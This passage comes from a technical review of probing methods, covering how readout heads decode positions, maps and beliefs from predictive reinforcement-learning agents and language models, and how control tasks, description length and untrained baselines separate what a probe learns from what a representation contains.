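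Because the bridge never moves, no trained head could test whether the activations contain its position. The direction from the agent to the bridge does vary, but predicting it would not help much, since a head could work it out from the agent's position and heading plus a memorised bridge position. Gornet and Thomson also compared distances between activation vectors with distances in the world. This comparison does not need a head to predict coordinates, but the network had still learned only one world.

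The high losses for randomly placed objects are also hard to interpret, because no representation could contain an object's exact position before the agent has seen it, and a random policy may leave it unseen for a long time. If an agent sees the object only halfway through each episode and remembers it perfectly from then on, the average loss in the 20-square example is still about 1.5 nats, ignoring what the agent learns from empty squares. A loss of 0.48 therefore combines information the network has forgotten with information the agent had not yet observed. Separating the two would require calculating the best prediction possible from the agent's observations.

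### Making the objects matter

A predictive network might fail to retain an object's position because the object hardly affects what the agent sees next. Guo and colleagues tested this by changing the environment so that touching an object teleported the agent. Teleporting changes the whole view, so a network that has not retained the object's position makes a large prediction error whenever the agent walks into the object.

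With this change, the object-position loss for action-conditioned CPC fell from 0.164 to 0.086. These two losses are comparable with each other but not with the 0.48 from the original room. The readout also kept the object on the map after it had left the agent's view. The head could not have read that position from the current image, and it could not have memorised it if the object's position varies between episodes.

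The result fits the idea that training a network to predict makes it retain information that affects later observations. But the loss might be lower even if the network's tendency to remember had not changed, because a sudden jump shows that the agent has just touched an object, which gives the history more evidence about where the object was. To test this, one could run the network trained without teleportation on episodes with teleportation and train a new head on its activations. If that head also reached a loss of about 0.086, the richer evidence would explain the improvement.

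The 2020 follow-up by Guo and colleagues, largely the same group, showed better memory without any such consequence. Their test had a small room with one red cube in a random place, a random policy and no reinforcement learning. A head trained alongside the network predicted the cube's position, again with no gradient passing back. They compared two training methods:

- In the full method, the network predicts compressed versions of future observations, and the compression learns in turn to predict the network's own state.
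- In the simpler version, the compression stays at its random initial weights.

Both networks seemed to encode the cube shortly after it came into view. Only the full method retained the cube's position well after the agent had looked away, and its head had a clearly lower loss. The two heads had the same task and the same opportunity to learn about the room, so the difference must come from the representations. This makes the comparison more informative than either loss alone. Guo and colleagues reason that if a network can predict that the agent will see the cube again after turning around, it must have remembered where the cube was.

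Much larger predictive models can still fail to represent hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, studied V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder turns the visible parts of a video into vectors and whose predictor fills in the vectors for the hidden parts. They hid a ball and compared the prediction for the hidden region with the encoder's vectors for two versions of the scene, one with the ball there and one without. This readout has no trained head that could memorise the answer.

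As a floor, they ran scenes in which the ball never appeared. The table covers one of the larger models, in the condition where the ball was moving and the rest of the frame stayed visible. It gives the share of scenes in which the model's prediction was closer to the version with the ball.

| Time since the ball was hidden | Ball shown earlier | Ball never shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 92% | 30% |
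| 0.27 s | 0% | 0% |

Despite the drop to 0%, predictions after a visible ball still differed from the control on a continuous measure for the full 3.5 seconds, but this trace of the ball was too weak to change the decision. Xie and Alanwar also put the ball in a box. A probe on the encoder could still decode the contents of the closed box for 3.5 seconds after the event. When they applied the same probe to the predictor's output half a second after the box had closed, it found the ball in only 2% of scenes, so the conclusion about the model depends on which part the probe reads.

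In a result similar to that of the teleport experiment, 3,000 further training steps on synthetic scenes with containers raised the predictor's score for a ball inside a container from 0.05 to 1.00. Two matched controls stayed at zero. Predictive training can evidently produce memory for hidden objects, but only if remembering them improves predictions on the training examples.

### Does an uncertain readout show an uncertain network?

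Guo and colleagues also concluded that their networks encode uncertainty as well as facts about the world. In a small gridworld, the head's prediction of the agent's position starts out spread over many squares and narrows as the agent gathers observations. In an environment with two hallways that look alike, the head divides its probability between them until the agent sees something that distinguishes them.

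These outputs are what one would want from a belief state, but a head that read only a vector of zeros would divide its probability the same way. It would learn from its labels that the agent is in each hallway half the time, just as it learned the fixed object positions.

The divided readout therefore shows only that the representation lacks the distinguishing fact, at least in a form this head can use. When the readout narrows at the right moment, the representation has acquired that fact. Three network states are enough to produce the whole sequence: one for the left hallway, one for the right, and whatever state the network was in before the agent saw the difference. That third state doesn't have to represent "equally likely to be left or right".

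A harder test would vary the strength of the evidence. For example, a blurred sign could be right 70% of the time and a sharp one 95% of the time. After a sign pointing to the left hallway, the correct probability for that hallway would be 0.70 if the sign was blurred and 0.95 if it was sharp. A head can produce both values, rather than a single average learned from the labels, only if the representation keeps information about the sign's reliability as well as the best guess.

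Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, distinguish the uncertainty that remains given the input from the uncertainty that remains given the neural activity. The second is generally larger, because noise in the brain destroys some information. A readout head estimates the second.

Walker and colleagues also list four criteria for claims that neural activity represents something. For uncertainty they amount to the following:

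- *Sensitivity*: the activity changes when the uncertainty changes.
- *Specificity*: it still does so when related features, such as image contrast, stay the same.
- *Invariance*: it does not change with unrelated features while the uncertainty stays the same.
- *Functionality*: the activity affects behaviour.

The hallway readout gives some evidence of sensitivity. It can't establish specificity, because the uncertainty ends just as a new sight appears, and the activity might reflect only the sight. The experiment couldn't test functionality, in the sense of whether the representation affects behaviour, because a random policy chose every action.

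Even if a head gave the correct probability for every grade of evidence, the network itself might not have computed the belief, since a powerful enough head can calculate it from any network that stores its inputs. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this the readout fallacy. They therefore train further probes to recover the raw inputs, to test whether the representation has also discarded information the belief doesn't need. Small networks trained on tasks such as combining two noisy cues failed this test. Contrary to earlier claims about such networks, they had mostly recoded their inputs rather than reduced them to a belief.

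This requirement may be too strict for an agent, because details it discards could matter later. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker category, in which the network keeps other information but a linear readout can extract the belief. Guo and colleagues used a head with two hidden layers, so its success does not show that their networks met even this weaker standard.

The concern about powerful probes also arises in practice. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used tasks simple enough for them to calculate the correct belief. In a game of choosing between two slot machines, a trained mapping could recover the belief fairly well even from untrained recurrent layers, which retain a jumbled record of the history. So they also trained a mapping from belief to representation, which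 fails if the network has kept much besides the belief. Agents trained to predict observations and rewards matched the correct beliefs more closely in both directions than agents trained on reward alone. This match was in a narrow layer after the recurrent one. The recurrent layers, the kind that Guo and colleagues had read, still kept much more than the belief.

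## Decoding maps from three kinds of memory

A recurrent network can keep a record of what an agent has seen without turning it into anything like a map. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) found this difference when comparing three kinds of memory. The readout head produced worse maps from a memory that stored a new vector at every step and discarded nothing than from a fixed-size memory that merged new information into old. How to interpret this result depends on how much processing the head is allowed to do, and researchers disagree about that.

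### An agent that also predicts images

The agent has a recurrent network that receives each image and updates a state b, from which a policy layer chooses the action. A second recurrent network, called SimCore, starts from b and receives only the agent's coming actions. After k steps its state s_k feeds a model of the image x that the agent will see at that moment. For the version that predicts a probability distribution over images, the loss is

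L = −log p(x_{t+k} | s_k)

The gradient flows back through SimCore into the first network, so that network learns to keep information useful for the prediction. The overshoot length is the largest k used in training, and Gregor and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 12.

Predicting one step ahead is enough in theory, because the probability of any future sequence is a product of one-step probabilities. A state that makes every one-step prediction perfectly therefore contains what longer predictions need. In practice, neighbouring images are so alike that forgetting a building the agent passed some time ago barely hurts a network's one-step predictions. Remembering the building helps more when predicting twelve steps ahead, because the agent may have turned around to face it by then.

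A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that longer predictions also supply more training labels, so better results would not show that one-step prediction is insufficient. The published settings weaken this objection because the model predicts two future images from each of six starting points at every overshoot length. They don't remove it, since at length 1 both predictions must be of the same image.

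Gregor and colleagues compared three losses. The contrastive loss is action-conditioned CPC, which trains the network to pick the true future out of false ones. The deterministic loss trains it to output a single predicted image. The generative loss uses a model that can spread its probability over several quite different images, which matters when the agent is about to turn a corner and has never seen what is beyond it.

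### Maps of a random city

Most of the decoding results come from the Random City environment. In each episode, a random number of randomly coloured boxes are placed on a flat plane as buildings. A hand-written program moves the agent between random points, without reinforcement learning, so the results concern what a network learns from prediction and don't cover how a policy would use it.

A single-layer head predicts the agent's position and orientation, and a convolutional head produces a map of the city from above. Neither passes a gradient into the state, which learns only from first-person views. Because every city is new, the map head can't memorise the layout in the way that Guo and colleagues' head memorised fixed objects. The map head can still learn the colour of the ground and the usual size of a building. In the decoded maps, buildings appear when the agent first sees them and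 remain after they leave its view.

Longer overshoot improved both position and map decoding for all three losses, up to a point. The contrastive loss gave the best position readouts at every length. The generative loss gave the best maps and gained the most from longer overshoot. Combining it with the compressive memory produced the best maps overall.

Gregor and colleagues quote two mean squared errors for the maps, about 160 for the contrastive loss with an overshoot length of 1 and about 117 for the generative loss with an overshoot length of 12 and the compressive memory. The second error is 27% lower, but the loss, overshoot length and memory all changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

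The two errors are also hard to interpret without knowing how well a head would do with no activations, and how well it would do with a perfect memory. A head with no activations could draw an average city, and its error might not be far above 160. Even a perfect memory would leave some error, because the sample maps come from step 70 of an episode, when some buildings may still be unseen.

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner later measured a lower and an upper bound for a similar test in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*. They scored wall maps only over the second half of each episode, after the agent had explored. In small mazes, a head that received only the current image got 84.1% of squares right, and a network trained directly on the wall labels got 99.7%. The best predictive network reached 94.0%, about 63% of the way between them. In large mazes it reached 80.5%, which would look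 fairly good on its own but is only 18% of the way between the bounds of 78.7% and 88.5%.

### Why the contrastive loss located the agent but drew poor maps

Gregor and colleagues attribute this to the false candidates, some of which come from other moments of the same walk and some from other episodes. An accurate record of position helps the network reject the first kind, since the agent is usually somewhere else at other moments. Candidates from other episodes show different cities, and they are as easy to reject as those with a different wall colour in the earlier example. One distinctive pair of buildings identifies the city, so the network can forget the other buildings and still reject these candidates.

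The generative loss penalises that kind of forgetting. When a forgotten building comes back into view, the model has to spread probability over many colours and shapes, leaving less for the true image. Gregor and colleagues present their account of the contrastive loss as a hypothesis. One could test it by drawing the false candidates from copies of the same city with a single building changed. The contrastive network would then need the whole map, and its map error should fall.

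In navigation tasks where the agent was also learning a policy by reinforcement learning, decoding was less stable, and the map error varied widely during training. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the policy's gradient may have altered the state, that the agent's routes may have changed, or that the head may have lagged behind the changing representation. Continuing to train the head on a frozen agent would reveal such a lag. Longer overshoot still gave better maps but did not raise the agents' rewards. These environments have permanent landmarks on the horizon, so an agent could find its way without a map.

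### The memory that discards nothing

All three memories include an LSTM, and two add an external store. The slot memory has 1,350 slots and writes a vector of 200 numbers into a new one at every step. The compressive memory, called a Kanerva machine, has 32 rows of 512 numbers however long the episode lasts. Its contents are a statistical estimate that it revises with each new observation, so a second look at a building updates what is already stored.

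The compressive memory gave clearly better maps than either the slot memory or the LSTM alone. Gregor and colleagues thought it more likely that their head could not extract the information from the slot memory than that the information was missing. The result also led them to question their definition of a belief state as any vector sufficient to predict future observations, because a complete recording of the past satisfies it. They concluded that they wanted something more compact and easier to access.

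The head received only a small summary of the slot memory. After 70 steps the memory holds 14,000 numbers. The published settings list three reads, each blending up to 50 slots into one vector, so the head receives 600 numbers besides the LSTM's state. The current state determines what those reads retrieve. For the compressive memory, Gregor and colleagues instead used a fixed set of learned read vectors. If the map loss trained these vectors, they could specialise in whatever helps to draw a city. The comparison therefore changed both the type of memory and how the head read it.

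### Total information and the case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues would measure what a memory contains by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the memory M reduces uncertainty about a fact Y:

I(Y; M) = H(Y) − H(Y | M)

The **data-processing inequality** limits this quantity. If Z is the agent's full history and f is any computation on it, then

I(Y; f(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z)

The reason is simple. Anyone who has Z can compute f(Z), so the best prediction from Z is at least as good as the best prediction from f(Z). Every memory is a computation on the history, so none can contain more about the city than the history does. If a second computation g can recover the history from the memory, the inequality applies in the other direction too:

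I(Y; Z) = I(Y; g(M)) ≤ I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; Z)

All the terms must then be equal, so a slot memory that stores the raw history has the largest mutual information possible. The actual slots contain compressed images, so the equality may not hold exactly. But on this definition, the poorer maps are not evidence that a memory storing the full history lacks information.

Pimentel and colleagues use the same definition to justify choosing the strongest probe, because H(Y) minus a head's average log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information I(Y; M), and a better head gives a tighter bound. They dismiss the worry that a strong probe may have learned the task by itself as a false dichotomy, since for mutual information a probe learning the task is no different from a representation containing the answer.

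Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far practice can depart from the theory. A probe reading the language model BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about Turkish parts of speech, while a probe reading a fixed vector for each word left 0.23 bits. BERT's activations determine which word is present, so they can't contain less information about its part of speech than the fixed vector does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of training a probe on limited data. The slot memory's poor maps look like the same kind of reversal, with the richer source scoring worse because its contents are harder to extract. Pimentel and colleagues concede that perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction.

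### Usable information and the case for limits

In symbols, the V-entropy of Xu and colleagues, which limits the predictors to a family V, and the information measure they build on it are

H_V(Y | M) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[M](Y)]

I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | M)

Here f[M](Y) is the probability predictor f gives to the true answer after reading M, and ∅ means it reads nothing. The second quantity is the **usable information**. It is never negative, because the family must include predictors that ignore their input.

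Suppose an agent starts out facing north in a corridor, and at each of 20 steps it either walks forward or turns around, with equal probability. After the last step, it faces north if it has turned an even number of times. One memory records all 20 steps as ones and zeros, and another keeps only the current heading. The table shows how many bits of information each memory contains about the current heading.

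| Memory | Any head | Linear head | Recurrent head that reads the log in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of 20 steps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Current heading | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The linear head cannot decode the heading from the log, because each entry is uncorrelated with the heading and no weighted sum of entries predicts it better than chance. A recurrent head succeeds by flipping a stored bit at every turn, as the second memory did while the agent moved. This processing cannot raise the log's mutual information with the heading, but it raises the information the linear head can use from 0 to 1 bit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also treats information as relative to an observer's computing power, and shows that deterministic computation can create it.

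The map errors fit this scheme because, for predictors that output an average with a fixed Gaussian spread, log loss is squared error up to scale and a constant. So the values 160 and 117 are rough estimates of H_V for convolutional heads that read each memory in a particular way. The memories may contain information that these heads don't extract.

The amount of training data also matters. A head that memorised answers for the 20-step log would need to see 2²⁰ (about a million) different histories. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the earlier argument to allow for this. They measure the information a learner can extract after a given number of examples, which processing can increase. With unlimited data, the measure approaches usable information for the learner's family, or mutual information if that family includes the true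 relationship.

### Neither strong nor weak probes are safe by default

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues disagree with Pimentel and colleagues that the goal of probing is to estimate mutual information, because a code that assigned each sentence a unique integer would have as much mutual information as BERT. They treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a network stores a fact, and use a probe to test that hypothesis.

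A weak head can miss a fact for reasons that have little to do with the memory. Pasukonis and colleagues gave their head the agent's coordinates, but if the memory stores "wall two squares ahead", the head still has to rotate and shift this to fit the map. A linear head performed poorly because it can only add up contributions from its inputs, which isn't enough to do this. Accuracy rose until the head had four layers and then levelled off. On an untrained network, the four-layer head did only marginally better than always giving the average map, so in this case the accuracy of a fairly strong head did not come from the head alone.

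A linear head's success can also mislead. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a wide and essentially random expansion of the input lets a linear probe read out almost any smooth function of that input, whether or not the network is organised around that function. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) seeks a principled middle ground by requiring that a family of probes stay the same when one rescales, rotates or shifts the representation. This requirement excludes some arbitrary choices, but several families of different strength could still meet it.

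Whether a memory encodes the map therefore depends on the family of heads used to decode it. The slot memory may encode the city for a head that can search every slot but not for a head limited to three reads.

### Choosing a head to match the policy

A probe for a question about the agent's own policy should come from the same family of functions as the policy network. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation. They tested this on attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. A probe built like one attention head recovered up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT, but BERT's own attention weights did not closely resemble grammatical trees. A matched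 probe measures how much information a component could use, which is an upper limit on how much it does use.

If the policy layer is linear, as in the maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues, the matching family of heads is linear too. If the policy reads from a slot memory, the head should get the same reads, followed by the same kind of layers. By that standard, a head with free access to every slot would overstate what the policy can use at that moment, and the limit of three reads that made the city maps look poor might be the right restriction.

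A network that acts over many steps can also retrieve different slots at each step. SimCore has the same architecture as the network it starts from, so it can read the slot memory again at each simulated step, while the map head must decode the whole city from one set of reads. SimCore might therefore correctly predict a building when the agent turns towards it, even if the decoded map omits that building. To estimate what a policy could use later on a route, the head would need to include the recurrent network and its repeated reads, as well as the final layer.

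Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a transformer that keeps the agent's past steps as separate memory entries. It learned to choose the best action in 5 × 5 grids, where every square got a new random code in each new grid. A linear decoder located the agent with an error of less than one square by the second of three layers, and it could also read the direction of the goal. It could read both from individual memory entries too, because the entries exchange information as they pass through the network. A linear decoder suits these entries fairly well, since an attention head also begins by applying linear maps to them. When Fang and Rajan blocked the second layer's access to entries near the agent or the goal, the network chose worse actions, so it was using those entries, though perhaps not the exact quantities the decoder read from them.

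An accurate map may matter little to the task, even when the policy can read it. In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to explore unfamiliar mazes with five memory designs. The wall-predicting head had no stop-gradient, so its loss trained every design to store the map. Only a grid of memory cells tied to places succeeded. During an episode, its error fell from 0.33 to 0.1, less than a third of any other design's error. Yet robots with all five designs explored comparable shares of the mazes, between 65.4% and 82.8%, so they could do this task about as well without an accurate map.

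## Measuring how much a probe learns by itself

A powerful head can extract more from a memory than a weak one, but it can also learn more from its own labels. The head used by Guo and colleagues, for example, memorised the positions of fixed objects. Researchers who probe language models have the same problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much each probe could memorise by also training it on random labels, which it could predict only by memorising them. Others adopted the method, but it fails for a maze agent if copied too literally.

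### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors. One kind of probe predicted each word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. Another predicted grammatical dependencies, or which other word in the sentence each word attaches to. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" attaches to "dog".

In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word in the vocabulary got one random tag, so if "dog" was tagged as an adverb, it was an adverb in every sentence. The tags were drawn in roughly their real proportions, so that guessing common tags would work no better than in the real task. For dependencies, each word randomly got one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

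ELMo cannot have learned these assignments from text. A probe has to work out which word it is reading and remember that word's random label, so it can only guess at words that were missing from its training data. Selectivity compares the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives the results for the first recurrent layer, in percent. The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix, so it is the closest equivalent to a linear probe for dependencies.

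| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

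Adding a hidden layer to a linear probe raises its accuracy by only 0.1 points on real parts of speech, but from 71.2% to 92.8% on random tags. The small gain on real tags may therefore come from the probe's greater capacity. The linear probe memorises too, since its 71.2% is far above chance.

Choosing a probe is harder for dependencies. The probes with hidden layers are three to five points more accurate than the bilinear one, but one of them did better on random labels than on real ones. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function cannot access some information about sentence structure, and they accept that a researcher might prefer a less selective probe in such cases.

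They also tried six ways of limiting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer, from 1,000 units to as few as 10, worked well for parts of speech. The tuned probe with one hidden layer still got 97.2% of real tags right, while its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the selectivity of the dependency probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by about two points. Training on fewer sentences helped for parts of speech but reduced accuracy on dependencies.

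Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, but it barely improved the selectivity of probes with hidden layers and sometimes reduced it. Stopping training early hardly affected part-of-speech selectivity, though it made the dependency probes with hidden layers more selective.

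### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure the effort needed to achieve it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob. If they both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits. An accurate probe therefore shortens the message, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

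The online code avoids sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at full price, log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the probe on those labels, which gives them identical copies, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all n labels. With blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the total is

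L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^{S−1} log₂ p_{θᵢ}(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

Here θᵢ denotes the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled that endpoint for each later block.

In a maze with 50 squares, encoding a label without a useful prediction takes log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, split into blocks that end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000. If a head reading one agent learns the rule from the first 100 labels and then needs 0.5 bits per label, the total is 564 + 450 = 1,014 bits. If a head reading another agent still predicts at chance after 100 labels and learns the rule only from 500, the total is 564 + 2,258 + 250 = 3,072 bits. Both heads end up equally accurate, but the second agent's position takes more data to extract.

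Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Each table cell gives the result for real tags first, then for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word's random tag depends only on the word, whereas its real tag may also depend on the sentence. The random tags still had a longer description length, 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe had to learn them word by word. At this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in 8 of 10 probe settings, but their description length was never shorter.

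A second method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes units that the probe does not need. The probe for the first recurrent layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The method reduced these to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. It therefore found a suitable probe size without the manual search that Hewitt and Liang needed.

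### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the real labels but trains the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent layer and trained a linear probe on the output. The probe labeled 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second recurrent layer, so judged by accuracy alone, training seemed to have added almost nothing.

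Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layer and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, so the probe got about 76% of random tags right on the untrained layer and about 65% on ELMo's. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to untrained activations making the word easy to recognise, since most words usually keep the same part of speech. ELMo's second layer reached the same accuracy with less help from word identity. Voita and Titov also found a clearer difference in code length than in accuracy. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with a trained first layer and 95.7% with a random one, while the code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

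In 2026, several researchers used untrained networks to check claims about what training had taught a model. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed brain-scan models to see whether they revealed which centre had made each scan. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.948 on a pretrained model and 0.956 on an untrained one. It scored 0.95 on the scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points and not passed through any model, so the information was already easy to read from the input.

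A probe can also decode accurate beliefs from an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on symbols from a random process with four hidden states, for which the exact belief is known. In the easiest version, a linear probe recovered the belief with an R² of 0.925. Its average error, measured as a KL divergence, was 0.029 on trained networks and 0.032 on untrained ones. A probe that received only the last four symbols had an error of 0.027. When the symbols were less informative, the four-symbol probe had less than half the error of the probe on the trained network. Decoding accurate beliefs from these transformers is therefore no evidence that training produced those beliefs.

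For other networks, comparison with an untrained baseline supports the claim that training added information about the hidden state. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, decoders identified the hidden state of the world from recurrent networks that had learned to estimate future reward. They were nearly as accurate as the exact belief and much more accurate than decoders applied to untrained networks.

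Using the same probe settings for a trained and an untrained network can make the untrained one look worse than it is. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* reports linear probes that located people and animals in drawn scenes from the activations of DINOv3, a large image model. The average R² was 0.88 for the pretrained model and 0.33 for a randomly initialized, untrained one. Both probes had the same fixed penalty on large weights, which lowered the untrained model's score because its activations varied less. Tuning the penalty raised that score to 0.66, which removed more than half of the apparent benefit of training.

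In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested which properties of trained weights affect how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. They studied image networks and defined the effect of learning as the reconstruction R² for the trained layer minus that for a random one. A random layer differs from a trained one in many ways, so they also copied single properties of the trained weights onto random layers. Copying the directions to which the trained weights respond raised R² in 11 of 13 models, whereas copying only the strengths of the responses tended to lower it. For an agent, one could similarly keep the trained visual network and randomise only the memory, to see which of them makes position decodable.

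### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues argue for always choosing the most accurate probe, and reject both selectivity and simplicity as criteria. They point out that random tags make the control task unnatural. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag. The best probe for the control is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although people also learn words by memorising.

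The two sides also disagree about one kind of error. Probes with a hidden layer often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined separate signs of a name and of a plural into a distinction that ELMo had not made. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer errors overall and so are less likely to mislead.

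Instead of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues use a simpler version of the representation, c(R), such as a fixed vector for each word. They call the information lost by this simplification the gain:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that controlling the labels is equivalent to controlling the full representation, provided the control is randomised.

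The objection to penalising memorisation is sound if the goal is to measure the total information in a representation. But someone reading an agent's beliefs needs to know whether a memory is stored in the prediction head or in the agent.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenged the assumption behind the control. They froze the weights of the language model GPT-2 and trained vectors placed before each sentence, instead of a probe on top, so that the model gave the label as its next word. They compared this method with ordinary probes on real and random part-of-speech tags. The table gives accuracy in percent.

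| Method | Pretrained, real tags | Pretrained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the pretrained model, at 19.8 points, so by the control task it learns the most by itself. But with an untrained GPT-2, its accuracy on real tags is barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, so by the untrained baseline it learns the least. Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. If that were true, replacing GPT-2 with an untrained copy would not lower accuracy on random labels, but it did for all three methods.

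This is probably because GPT-2's pretrained activations make words easy to tell apart, which helps a lot in memorising a tag for each, rather than because GPT-2 contained the random tags. Prompting also differs from a readout head because the added vectors change the activations inside the network. The drop for ordinary probes is more relevant here. It suggests that selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, so a difference in selectivity between two agents may come from either.

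### Predicting activations from properties

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of the representation a property accounts for, even if the probe has memorised nothing. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) identified the speaker from a speech model's activations with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures don't show that the speaker accounts for more of the representation, since the two tasks differ in difficulty.

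They therefore proposed an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from the properties. It is a linear regression whose inputs describe the sound, the speech sounds and the speaker. Its error is the share of the activations' variance that it fails to explain. Refitting it without one property shows how much that property contributed beyond the others.

Leaving out the speaker increased the error less than leaving out either of the other two, although the speaker was the easier property to decode. Shen and colleagues also tested a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers. A probe could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, but leaving speech sounds out of the regression barely changed the error. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* found a similar gap for DINOv3. Object positions were easy to decode, but they accounted for only 18% of the variance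 of the activations, compared with 2% in a random network.

For a maze agent, one could predict the activations from position, velocity and features of the current image, then repeat the regression without position. Comparing the two fits would show whether position explains any variance that velocity and the image features do not. But the result depends on which other properties the regression includes and in how much detail it describes them, and a linear regression misses nonlinear relationships. A property that explains little variance may still affect the agent's actions.

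### Renaming the squares of a maze

Suppose a maze has 50 squares, as Static 1 did, and a linear head correctly identifies the agent's square 95% of the time. An obvious control task is to randomly give each square a new, unique name and retrain the head.

The head computes a score wₛ · h + bₛ for each square s and turns the scores into probabilities. If square 7 is now called 31, the head can use its old output 7 weights for output 31. If it does this for all 50 squares, it assigns the same probabilities as before under the new names, so the accuracy is still 95% and selectivity is zero. Selectivity would be zero whether the agent tracked its position perfectly or its activations were pure noise.

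A head with hidden layers has the same problem, because you can rearrange its last layer in the same way. Measuring description length doesn't help either. The head learns the new names as quickly as the old ones, so both take the same number of bits.

Random tags work for words because thousands of words share 45 tags. Assigning the tags at random puts unrelated words in the same class, and the probe has to memorize which ones. Renaming squares one to one doesn't create any new classes.

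Grouping the squares at random would create them, but the result would depend on how the agent stores its position. Suppose the real task is to say whether the agent is in the west or east half of the maze, and the control paints each square red or blue at random. Compare two agents that both represent their square exactly:

- One agent has a separate unit for each square. A linear head can assign a colour to each unit, so it gets both tasks entirely right, and selectivity is zero.
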